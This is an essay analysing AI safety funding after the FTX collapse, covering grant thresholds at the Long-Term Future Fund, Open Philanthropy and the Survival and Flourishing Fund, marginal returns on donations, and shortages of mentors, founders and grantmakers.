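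Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund also grew, from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023). Before November 2022 the fund's threshold was a score of 2.0, and too few applications reached even that for the fund to spend $7.5 million in any six months. By August 2023 enough applications reached it to spend that amount. The fund's managers thought that both the number and the quality of applications had risen. Some of the new applicants may have been people who could no longer get funding from FTX.

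Over the same period, the Long-Term Future Fund went from being short of projects to being short of money. The manager who gave the 50% figure also said that a lack of great applications held the fund back more than a lack of money. In mid-2023, with donations down and future income uncertain, the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had met its standard for funding. These grants are some of the clearest evidence of unfunded opportunities in AI safety.

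In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave ten examples, again lightly fictionalised, of proposals it had narrowly turned down for lack of money. They cost between $7,000 and $130,000 each, and about $467,000 together. One applicant, a British researcher at a Washington think tank, had informal job offers from the American government and wanted $10,000, mainly for an immigration lawyer to help him get the residence permit the jobs required. Caleb Parikh wrote that grants just above the bar looked much like these and that quality didn't drop sharply there, although it had in the past. In a later post, *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the fund said it expected extra donations to pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

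So around the end of 2023, the marginal return on small grants was falling slowly near the fund's bar. A large donor can't infer much from this, because the extra sums were at most a few million dollars. Even the $10 million budget that the fund considered equals only $20 million a year, or about 1% of what funders expect to give in 2026.

At least four of the ten examples would help someone change careers, finish a doctorate or find a job in policy. Several of these might produce results too late for a donor who expects transformative AI by the end of 2027. That donor would then run out of grants worth funding on the list sooner than a donor with long timelines. This is an inference from the grants' purposes, since the fund didn't sort its applications by timeline.

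Other funders could publish the value of the good projects they turn away. Austria's national science fund, the FWF, does this for research in general. It approved 24% of applications in 2025, and the FWF's *High demand for research funding continues* (2026) estimates that it has to leave about €60 million of excellent research unfunded each year. The second figure shows that the fund is short of money as well as selective.

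### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes grants to established organisations as well as small projects. Its evaluators come close to drawing the curve directly, by specifying how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant at every level of funding. Software combines their estimates with the judgement of the main donor, Jaan Tallinn, about how far to trust each evaluator. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the recommended amounts, but not the curves behind them or the number of applicants.

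SFF recommended $34.3 million in its 2025 round, compared with an advance estimate of $10–20 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 recommended organisations by cause and put AI's share at 86%, or close to $30 million. Nearly $10 million of the total is in matching pledges, which organisations receive only if they also raise money elsewhere.

An overshoot that large is weak evidence that good applications hadn't run out at the planned budget. Evaluators who saw too few could have recommended less, but the total also depends on how much Tallinn wanted to give, and the fund doesn't explain the increase.

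The evaluators also seem to have disagreed a lot about which projects were good. They worked in three groups: a main group, one with a special interest in fairness and one with a special interest in freedom. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the fairness and freedom groups to recommend $2–4 million each, but the fairness group recommended $1.8 million and the freedom group $14 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got about $1.56 million from the freedom group and $46,000 from the main group. MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, got $289,000 from the main group and nothing from the other two. Some of these gaps may exist only because one group's money left less for another to fund. Even so, Tallinn could have seen a very different supply of good projects if he had relied on different evaluators.

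After its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also published a list of further funding opportunities, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Its evaluators presumably thought the organisations listed could put more money to good use.

Less evidence is available for 2026. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gave September as the expected date for the main round's recommendations. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15–25 million in its first round and to announce recommendations around 22 October. Neither round's results appear to have been published by early December.

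A smaller round in the summer offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, promised decisions by 28 July, but those results don't seem to be public either. A commenter called Mckiev, who was answering applicants' questions about the round, had the impression that there was more than enough money and too few great applicants. EA Funds said almost the opposite about small grants when it launched its new fund a month or two later. Scores from this round would help show which view is more accurate.

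As more of these rounds report, donors who add up their application counts may count the same project more than once. The Long-Term Future Fund sent almost all of its open applications to Lightcone Commons where the applicants agreed, and Lightcone also imported proposals from Manifund and grantmaking.ai. One funder may also reject a project that another funds.

### What happens to the rejected projects

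A commenter on the Future Fund's update suggested that the fund score every proposal, set a cut-off, and compare the funded projects just above it with the rejected ones just below a few years later. The two groups would have looked almost equally good at the start, so most of the later difference between them should come from the money. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The commenter also suggested approving some grants at random, which would make the comparison more reliable.

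Either method would estimate the marginal return directly. The Future Fund had planned to review its regranting more systematically after the trial ended in October 2022, but FTX collapsed a few weeks later.

The Long-Term Future Fund's records would suit the method well, because its managers scored applications most carefully near the threshold. In 2023 the fund was working on a follow-up of past grants, especially those that paid people to learn new skills. Its managers had the impression that these grants often helped people start useful work quickly, but they had no figures to share. Such a study would also need to include rejected applicants, some of whom probably made the same career change without the fund's money.

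## What happened when FTX's money disappeared

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety lost a large funder within days, but most of the projects that funder might have paid for remained. This was a natural experiment, in which outside events change one thing and leave the rest roughly as it was. It is the closest the field has come to seeing the same list of projects under two different budgets.

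When money disappears, the remaining funders have to turn down some projects that they would have funded before. The better those projects are than the ones funders had rejected even before the loss, the more steeply the marginal return falls as spending rises.

### What the field lost

The Future Fund had planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and it had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). In November its team resigned, and Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes researchers at leading universities who had never received their promised money. Others were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to, and a Cambridge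 student dropped out after a grant fell through.

People in AI safety had expected far more money from FTX than it had paid. The Future Fund's AI grants came to only about $20 million by June 2022, but Open Philanthropy had predicted that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI and pandemics. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), called that prediction very wrong in hindsight. He said the collapse cut the funding his organisation expected for such work by more than half.

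So the loss of FTX's money mostly disrupted plans for future spending. A funder that had expected another donor to give billions in later years has reason to raise its bar for grants immediately, even if it can spend as much this year as last.

### How Open Philanthropy set a new bar

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, responded in November by pausing most new longtermist commitments, those for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. He explained in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that his staff would now choose among many more projects and have to fund a smaller share of them. The pause exempted urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear a higher bar.

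A commenter on that announcement argued that the marginal return on money should now be unusually high, because funding had fallen while talent, ideas and earlier vetting had not changed. Another commenter pointed out that FTX's support didn't prove a project was worth saving.

Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees in its own focus areas. They could apply if their grant money had never arrived, or if they wanted to set aside what they had received for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy eventually gave individuals in this group a total of $753,162 for their career-transition plans, much less than the Future Fund had been giving.

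In Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (January 2023), Karnofsky described the four steps he and his colleagues took to set a new funding bar.

1. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants their teams had made over the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged the rankings. Of any two grants, the higher one was the grant they would make if they could make only one. They relied on rough estimates of impact and on intuition, and they added some grants by FTX-linked funders to the list.
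2. They sometimes split a grant into slices. The first $1 million for an organisation might rank far above the next $1 million, because extra money for a single project also has diminishing returns.
3. They worked out how much they could spend each year if the money for longtermist grants had to last 20 to 50 years.
4. They sorted the ranked grants into tiers, added up the cost of funding everything down to each tier, and chose a cut-off, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition".

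| Tier | New guidance | Share of past longtermist dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Fund | About 40% |
| 5 | Fund under some conditions, such as a quick investigation | About 30% |
| Below 5 | Don't fund | About 30% |

Under the new bar, between 40% and 70% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted would still have qualified, with Karnofsky's point estimate at 55%. He added that the other 45% had not gone to bad grants. The figures cover all longtermist grants, and he gave no separate number for AI.

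The 55% shows how far the cut-off moved up the list, but not how much worse the dropped grants were than those that stayed. They could have been nearly as good, or a tenth as good. Estimating how much the value of the marginal grant rose takes a mathematical model of the curve. One outside commenter guessed that the bottom of tier 4 hardly differed from the top of tier 5, which would mean the curve was shallow near the bar. The heads of several grant-funded organisations offered to have their tiers made public. A published list would have let other donors look for good projects just below the line.

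Karnofsky also acknowledged that the bar came from a budget. Ideally, he wrote, a funder would estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant, then fund those worth more per dollar than the last grant it would ever want to make. He had seen and made several attempts at this, but none had produced numbers he trusted enough to act on.

Karnofsky's budget depended on how long the money should last. At a 5% return, a funder can spend about 8% of its starting capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50 years. The new policy left room for spending to roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace, so it implied spending about 4% a year. A donor who expects transformative AI within five years and wants to spend everything by then can spend about 23% a year. With the same capital, that donor would have had almost six times Open Philanthropy's annual budget and could have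 funded much lower-ranked projects. This comparison is an inference from Karnofsky's figures, but it implies that the bar in 2023 was high partly because Open Philanthropy planned to spend over decades.

Open Philanthropy didn't cut its budget either. Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects had lost their other funder. Berger later reported that grants to reduce catastrophic risks hadn't increased much in 2023, and that most of that year's expansion had been in staff. Open Philanthropy therefore had a similar budget but more projects seeking funding, which raises the bar for funding as a smaller budget would.

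### Which small grants dropped out

The Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022, and to 2.9 by August 2023. In its April 2023 report on past grants, the fund calculated that the threshold it adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. It also put grants on hold in mid-2023.

Three more of the fictional examples in the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* give an idea of what it gave up:

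- At the old threshold of 2.0, the fund might have paid $58,000 for a communications firm to teach staff at longtermist organisations to communicate better.
- At 2.5, that grant would have dropped out, but the fund might still have paid $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts about this century's importance into Spanish.
- With only $100,000 to spend in six months, it would have kept grants like $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to spend a year studying how advanced AI models fail.

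The communications training sounds useful, though it's hard to believe it would do as much good per dollar as the research. The Spanish translation is harder to rank. A few examples can't show how quickly projects become less valuable as funding grows, but they suggest that the fund lost fairly ordinary projects in the first round of cuts and would have lost much better ones if its money had nearly run out.

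Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, described a more typical borderline case, in which a recent graduate of a leading university wants six to twelve months of support for a project that excites a mentor but not the fund's managers. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have just passed the old threshold but fallen slightly short of the 2.5 threshold. The higher bar therefore seems to have excluded many people at the start of their careers, whose best work would come years later. If so, the funding shortage hurt long-timeline work more than short-timeline work, though the fund never sorted its grants by timeline.

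In August 2023, Caleb Parikh expected the Long-Term Future Fund's shortage of money to ease. He guessed that $100 given then was as useful to the fund as $140 given three months later, because he hoped large donors would return and donations would rise in December. Another manager doubted these numbers. By November 2024, the fund was still weighing grants such as a six-month stipend for independent research that included detecting deception by AI systems.

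### Wentworth's claim and the replies

In July 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that money had become the field's main shortage. For several years, funders had told him that they had money left over after paying for every project they found promising, but within the previous month or two, he said, they had begun to run short. He cautioned that he wasn't a grantmaker, was repeating casual conversations, and didn't know whether the change would last.

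Several people who raised or distributed money agreed. Someone from FAR AI, a nonprofit research group, and someone from the Long-Term Future Fund each said their organisation could definitely use more funding. Another reply promoted the Center for AI Safety, which was also short of money. All three organisations were looking for donors, but they were at least describing their own budgets.

FAR's representative added that organisations could save money with little or no loss of output by putting idle cash into funds paying about 5%, bargaining harder with suppliers and trimming office perks. If so, some of the extra money in 2022 had bought very little, and the first cuts after FTX collapsed would have eliminated less good work than the field's average return on spending would suggest.

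Other replies blamed a shortage of grantmakers. Open Philanthropy staff had told one person at a conference that they had too few qualified people to hand out AI safety money fast enough. Someone else objected that Open Philanthropy had just raised its funding bar, as a funder would if money were scarce. Both shortages can exist at once. A large foundation may leave small projects waiting because nobody has time to assess them, while a small fund rejects them because it has no money.

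One commenter's figures for AI safety grants in 2022 support this. Open Philanthropy made 53, averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000. The commenter thought that individuals and small projects were shorter of money than established organisations.

Lightspeed Grants, a new programme, had $5 million to distribute. An unsuccessful applicant reported that about 600 people and groups had asked for roughly $150 million in total, or $350 million if each received the most it could use. Wentworth had heard that far more of these applications looked promising than the programme could fund. But another commenter built a rough model of the round and estimated that only $2–3 million of the requests were of high quality, which would make $5 million more than enough. The model's full range was $25,000 to $25 million, so it supports neither view very well.

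The same discussion covered what would happen if governments spent $100 billion a year on alignment, about 50 times what funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Wentworth thought the results would be at least ten times worse than simple scaling up would suggest. He argued that officials can't tell good alignment research from bad, so people with only nominally relevant projects would soon make up more than 90% of the field. They would set its standards and decide who got the next grants, and competent researchers would struggle to find one another. He also expected public money to speed up AI development enough to make the overall effect negative.

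Wentworth's critics answered that alignment was still a smaller field than linguistics, and that France's many secure, publicly funded posts had helped make it a leader in mathematics. One noted that machine learning is huge and still makes progress, perhaps because experiments quickly show whether an idea works. Wentworth replied that alignment's most dangerous problems give researchers no such feedback. If he is right, returns fall fastest where funders find it hardest to judge the work. A donor who can tell good research from bad could then still find good grants after most of the field's money had begun to achieve little.

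### Why the higher bar doesn't give the slope

Other changes around November 2022 make this natural experiment less clean. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half that year, and much of the loss came from the drop in the share price of Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded. Karnofsky named both that drop and the growth of the longtermist community as further reasons for a higher funding bar.

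Global health offers a rough comparison because the Future Fund focused on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy roughly doubled its bar for global health, citing the drop in assets and other factors. It had begun to adjust that bar by mid-2022, months before FTX failed, according to Berger in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. The longtermist bar would therefore probably have risen somewhat even if FTX had survived.

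It is unclear how much the bar would have risen, because Berger thinks projects are distributed differently in the two areas. In his view, global health projects cluster near the bar, so a small rise excludes many of them. Projects to reduce catastrophic risks are more spread out, with some far above the bar and others far below. This implies that returns fall more steeply for catastrophic risks than for global health. His view is one of the few direct statements by a large funder on this question, but he gave no figures.

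He also wrote that losing more than half of the expected funding should make the marginal dollar more than twice as valuable. This estimate comes from Open Philanthropy's assumption, used where it lacks clear data, that 1% less funding makes the next dollar about 1% more valuable, so halving the funding doubles that value. Nobody had measured the value of marginal projects before and after the collapse, so the estimate isn't evidence for the assumption.

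Meanwhile, the number of projects was growing. One of Wentworth's commenters estimated that AI safety funding had stayed roughly flat for two years while the number of researchers grew by about 30% a year. At those rates, funding per researcher would have fallen by about 40% over the two years.

OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month FTX collapsed. Berger described a surge of public and political interest in AI's risks, and layoffs at technology companies freed skilled people to work on them. One commenter left Waymo, the self-driving car company, after a hiring freeze and layoffs, and began researching how AI models work internally. Another left Amazon during layoffs and said the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 had made AI safety seem more urgent.

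FTX had also increased the number of people seeking funding. According to another commenter, its money and low bar for grants encouraged people to start projects and join the field, and many of them were still looking for support after the money was gone. Some organisations also held back FTX money they had received, in case they had to return it.

All these changes would have raised the bar even if returns fell slowly, so someone who attributed the whole rise to the loss of FTX's money would overestimate how quickly returns fall. There is a smaller error in the other direction, because some people gave up when their grants fell through and their projects no longer appeared among those funders had to reject.

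FTX's collapse is better evidence about the supply of good funding opportunities. In 2023, funders were turning down small projects that would have met their 2022 standards, so good opportunities had not run out at 2022's level of spending, at least among grants of tens of thousands of dollars.

### The gaps in 2024 and 2025

By late 2024, reports of unfunded projects had more to do with one donor's choices. Benjamin Todd, who had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, published a list of funding gaps that December. More than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which Open Philanthropy advised. According to Todd, Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, high school outreach, work on the moral status of digital minds, and the rationality community, a movement about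 clear thinking that included many early AI safety researchers. Many think tanks outside the United States also avoided the foundation's money because they didn't want to appear to be under American influence.

Todd guessed that organisations in these groups had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. The fund had planned to give $5–15 million and gave more than $19 million, but he said this still left gaps.

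Some of Todd's examples were well-known technical groups that could take large sums. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had a budget in the millions and received $250,000 from the round. METR, another testing group, had enough money for the moment, but its computing costs were growing very fast. Todd thought adding fellows to the MATS training programme probably had diminishing returns but was still a reasonable use of money. He offered the list as a rough lower bound on what a donor could do with another $10 million, and expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

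Ten months later, a much-repeated figure appeared in Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Its staff said that they could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. They gave four reasons:

- Good Ventures chose not to fund some outstanding projects, such as certain conservative policy groups.
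- Policy groups gain influence from a mix of donors, and many grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from one source.
- New funders could make bets that Open Philanthropy had missed.
- The whole field was underfunded for the size of the risk. Climate philanthropy, for example, was about 20 times larger.

The first three concern who gives the money. An outside dollar could be worth five times as much as one from Good Ventures, even if returns had barely diminished, because Good Ventures couldn't or wouldn't fund the same projects. Only the fourth concerns the field's general need for money, and its comparison with climate spending doesn't measure what another dollar would do.

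The second reason can also make a gift more valuable. If a group wants no more than half of its budget to come from Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor can let it accept one more from the foundation. The foundation's dollar would otherwise have done some good elsewhere, so its full value shouldn't be credited to the outside gift.

Suppose the group's work is 1.5 times as valuable per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outside dollar adds 1.5 units of value, and moving the foundation's dollar adds another 0.5, for a total of 2. If the work is three times as valuable, the total is 5. With a full match, a claim of 2–5 times requires projects that are only 1.5 to 3 times as good. Todd's guess about the higher bar covered the same range, perhaps by coincidence. Open Philanthropy didn't show how it reached its figure, which it published while looking for donors who could give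 at least $250,000 a year.

Staff at the largest funder also admitted that they had been slow to respond when advances in AI raised the returns to technical research. By 2025 they were trying to catch up. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had made some grants for this work in the meantime. The largest funder's delay therefore explains part of the gap.

By 2026 the same funder, Coefficient Giving, had much more money, but its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes critical gaps for which it had received no good applications. As its staff's timelines shortened, they put more effort into identifying missing work and finding people to do it. This takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing proposals, so they closed an open call to free up time.

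## Surveys and interviews on shortages of people

Besides money, every grant needs people to found the project, supervise its junior staff, do the daily work, and judge the proposal for the funder. Training takes weeks for some of these roles and years for others.

A shortage of any of them lowers the marginal return on money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a research group has three senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors well, and each junior costs $200,000 a year. The first $2.4 million pays for twelve well-supervised juniors. Another $800,000 pays for four more, but each senior then has five or six to supervise, so the new juniors learn less and the original twelve get less help. The extra money may achieve almost nothing, even though the group's average return still looks good. If the group finds a fourth senior researcher, the same $800,000 does as much good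 as the money before it, not counting the new senior's pay.

Returns can therefore fall steeply within a year but much more slowly over a decade, depending on how fast the field can produce the people it lacks.

### Too few mentors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and foundations. Most interviews were about technical research, and fewer covered policy.

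Teichman concluded that technical organisations are limited mainly by a lack of senior researchers who can supervise others. Even with money available, a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision. They rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust, because a bad hire would use up time they don't have. Some larger organisations, however, had room for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

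He doesn't say how many juniors one senior can supervise, but MATS's programme gives a rough idea. Each cohort places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Those fellows are newcomers on a short programme, so an established research group could probably manage more juniors per senior.

BlueDot, a training organisation, talked to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* and heard much the same. The managers most wanted people who could lead work on their own. Few candidates have five or more years of experience in AI safety, so employers look for a strong record in another field and serious concern about AI risk.

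Teichman's interviewees also thought AI was raising the standard for new entrants. Senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they could spot and correct badly designed code. Juniors often accepted whatever the tools produced, and someone had to rewrite it later. Over the next two to five years, the organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people who could choose research directions and manage AI systems.

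This could make the shortage of senior people worse, but it might also let each of them use more money. A senior researcher who directs AI systems instead of supervising four juniors can spend more on computing power without waiting for anyone to finish training. The interviews, now a year old, don't show which effect is larger.

Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many of the 23 people named a shortage of mentors as the main problem. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and it ends the report by asking for donations. But the main finding isn't especially convenient for MATS, because a shortage of mentors is a reason to doubt the value of training more juniors. A reader who asked whether anyone had checked the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report was told that nobody had done so systematically, but that they seemed to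 have been roughly right.

### The evidence for each role

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews what people in the field published about hiring over roughly the previous three years. Its author gathered the material in late April and added five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff.

| Role | Signs of a shortage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers | Many juniors but few seniors and research managers, and few programmes for AI security | Reliable figures on how many fellows stay in the field |
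| Policy staff | Unpublished hints of demand for people with both technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators | Recent public data, since the fullest account dates from 2023 |
| Operations and fieldbuilding | Hundreds of people apply for many jobs, but almost none meet the requirements | Published data on senior operations jobs |
| Grantmakers | Coefficient Giving has struggled to fill posts | Hiring needs at other foundations |
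| Leaders and founders | Anecdotes about long searches for a leader | Any systematic data |

There is little evidence on whether founders are scarce, though funders often say they are. The reviewer found no solid evidence of a shortage and no incubator that had published any. They guessed that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, and that fewer survive. There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. EA Funds and Coefficient Giving have since said that good founders are hard to find, but neither published supporting data.

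A shortage of leaders could also be hard to see from outside. When an organisation can't find a new director, one of its researchers may take the job out of a sense of duty, and the post then looks filled.

The review gives better evidence of demand for AI security, which protects AI systems and companies from theft and attack. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills. In policy, some limits on hiring have little to do with training. Jobs often require someone to live in Washington or Brussels, hold a particular citizenship or pass a security check, so even a large pool of applicants can include few who are eligible.

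The reviewer had worked in AI safety for only four months and acknowledged the gaps. They also warned that most of the material came from a few organisations, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving. The section on technical researchers relies on interviews by Teichman and BlueDot, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

### Over twenty programmes for researchers, seven for everyone else

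In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which both run AI safety talent programmes, counted the field's fellowships. They found more than 20 for researchers, which they expected to train 2,000–2,500 people that year, and about seven for other roles, such as programme managers, operations staff and communications specialists, with around 300 fellows.

They also reported that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attract between zero and five, despite hundreds of applications. To count as qualified, an applicant had to be generally competent, strongly committed to the mission and familiar with AI safety. Employers would find more candidates if they didn't require familiarity with AI safety, though Kairos and Constellation think someone without it would miss good opportunities.

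The number of research fellows is very large relative to the field's current workforce, which is estimated at about 1,000 to a few thousand people. The last careful count that the talent review could find was from 2023. The fellowship total may count some people more than once, since people often go through several programmes in turn on their way into research.

Supervising that many fellows would take between 560 and 690 mentors if every fellowship had as few fellows per mentor as MATS and every mentor took part three times a year. MATS (2026) is moving to three programmes a year. Many fellowships probably provide less supervision, but their graduates may then need more of it in their first jobs.

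Kairos and Constellation think each additional researcher now brings smaller returns, especially outside the top 10% of research talent. Such direct claims about marginal returns are unusual in this literature. They base this judgement on two years of running programmes and about 30 conversations with senior leaders. They published it while recruiting for the Generator Residency, their new programme for people in non-research roles, so they had a reason to stress the shortage of people for those roles.

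The talent review supports them. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also take fewer people than they have room for. Funding more places wouldn't help those programmes much unless they lowered their standards or found better ways to choose applicants.

### How many people judge the grants

In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The estimate rose to 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs.

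Manifund's funder bulletin gives a second count, based mainly on funders' staff pages. In November, 43 of the 119 Coefficient Giving staff who worked on grants were on AI-focused teams. Manifund also counts a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff, which brings the total to 75 for Coefficient Giving and about 140 for all 13 funders in its table.

These funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, which is between $13 million and $62 million per person, depending on which count is used. The funders also differ widely from one another. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million with about one full-time employee, while BlueDot has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000.

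Hazell worries that money is growing faster than the number of people who can direct it. From old staff lists, he estimated that Coefficient Giving's programme staff grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or roughly 25–35% a year. Its AI safety commitments doubled in 2025 and are on track to nearly triple in 2026. Some teams have grown faster. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. The talent review suggests, as a guess, that growing any faster might lower quality.

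It is harder to tell how recent the growth is. In July, Manifund put Coefficient Giving's grant staff at 70, about 30 of whom worked on AI. By November the number of grant staff had risen by 49, but the organisation's total staff had grown by only about 37, so part of the increase must come from a different way of counting or from existing staff moving into grant work.

When Hazell worked at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, wrote in May 2026 that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. He said that if he hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

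Several readers doubted that the problem was really a lack of grantmakers. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to assess such groups, and they manage to give away millions. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

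- It wants donors other than Coefficient Giving.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear the funding bar.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and nobody has had time to look again.
- It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

More grantmakers would help with the last two, but the others would remain however many people Coefficient Giving hired.

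Another reader divided a rough estimate of 1,400 AI safety workers by 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers per grantmaker, or about three organisations of ordinary size. That seems manageable, particularly when many grants are renewals. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio left out people who would work on AI safety if someone funded them.

Muehlhauser expected his team to spend most of its new staff time identifying missing projects and recruiting founders for them. If so, the shortage of grantmakers is partly a shortage of founders, and the value of another grantmaker depends on how well this search works. Muehlhauser says it has been very successful, but one commenter wanted much more evidence before taking such a job. Caleb Parikh has similar doubts about evaluators' hours.

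Foundations could also hire faster by accepting more applicants. Coefficient Giving received over 1,500 applications in that round, but Muehlhauser says it routinely hires fewer people than planned because too few meet its standard. Managers have little time to train those who fall short. Hazell says organisations hire carefully because a grantmaker's mistakes are costly and harder for a busy manager to catch than a researcher's, though he thinks Coefficient Giving has probably hired too slowly.

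If an average applicant could easily have placed $30 million well, hiring one would have been worth a lot of a manager's time. The empty posts suggest either that spending more money well takes unusual judgement or that the hiring standard is too high. In the first case, returns would fall quickly once a funder ran out of skilled evaluators, while in the second, a funder could raise its capacity fairly easily.

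### From a shortage to a marginal return

None of these sources measures what another dollar would achieve. Managers asked about hiring will describe hiring problems, and most employers in any field would like more experienced staff. A statement that mentors are scarce could mean that the next dollar does 10% less good than the last one, or almost no good.

A better survey would ask people to trade one resource for another, as Benjamin Todd did informally in 2021 when he weighed a well-suited recruit against a large donor. The interviewers in 2025 and 2026 report no such comparison. Even a survey like this would describe an average organisation, while a donor wants to know about the next project that needs money.

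Shortages can also show where money would be unusually effective. The talent review argues that a good head of operations can allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Research managers can take over some of the supervision that senior researchers do, and they don't need to be great researchers. A grant to hire one of these people could have a high return even at an organisation where a grant for five more junior researchers would have a low one.

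### Buying more people

Money can increase the supply of people, because donors can pay for training, offer better salaries or help people start organisations. MATS, for example, was a side project run by students when it received its first grant, $250,000 in 2019, according to Alexander Berger's account, quoted by Hazell. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded AI safety organisations.

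Two incubators also provide some evidence about founders. Eleven organisations took part in Catalyze Impact's London incubation programme in winter 2024–25, and several soon received initial funding. Halcyon Futures, which incubates and funds new organisations, reports 30 launches in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Neither figure shows how many of these founders would have started an organisation anyway.

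The time needed varies a lot from role to role.

| People needed | How money can add them | Lead time, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers | Fellowships | About 10 weeks for the autumn 2026 MATS programme |
| Generalists, such as programme managers | Training residencies | About 11 weeks for the Generator Residency, which hopes to place most job-seekers within another year |
| Mentors | Years of research work, or recruits from other fields | No measured figure, though few candidates have five years in the field |
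| Founders | Incubators and seed grants | Five days for BlueDot's incubator course, but about three years from the first grant to Timaeus until its merged organisation received $160 million |
| Grantmakers | Jobs at foundations | Within 18 months for some recent graduates, while more senior posts may need six or more years of experience |

These times measure different things. A fellowship ends on a fixed date, but some of Teichman's interviewees said three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently. Manifund's figure for Timaeus describes an unusually successful organisation, so most new groups would take longer to use that much money, if they ever could.

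The table also shows why spending more on training can worsen the shortage of mentors at first. A new fellow takes up a mentor's time within weeks but may need years to become a mentor. A donor who pays for many more fellowships this year could therefore lower the return on everyone's money for a while and raise it later. How much this matters under short timelines depends on how many years remain for new fellows to become mentors.

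Senior people can also do only one job at a time, and someone who can supervise researchers may also be able to found an organisation or judge grants. A grantmaker told the talent reviewer that moving an experienced person into grantmaking can be a net loss for the field. Paying to fill one senior post may leave another empty unless the recruit comes from outside the field.

There are people outside the AI safety community to recruit. One reader of the review disputed its claim that almost no one outside that community has fieldbuilding experience, pointing to environmental, labour and religious movements with tens of thousands of organisers. The reviewer accepted that such people exist but said employers don't know where to find them. Coefficient Giving also sees leading AI companies as a source of recruits, and thinks many of their staff could do more good by starting their own projects.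 However, if those staff already work on safety, their employers would lose safety workers.

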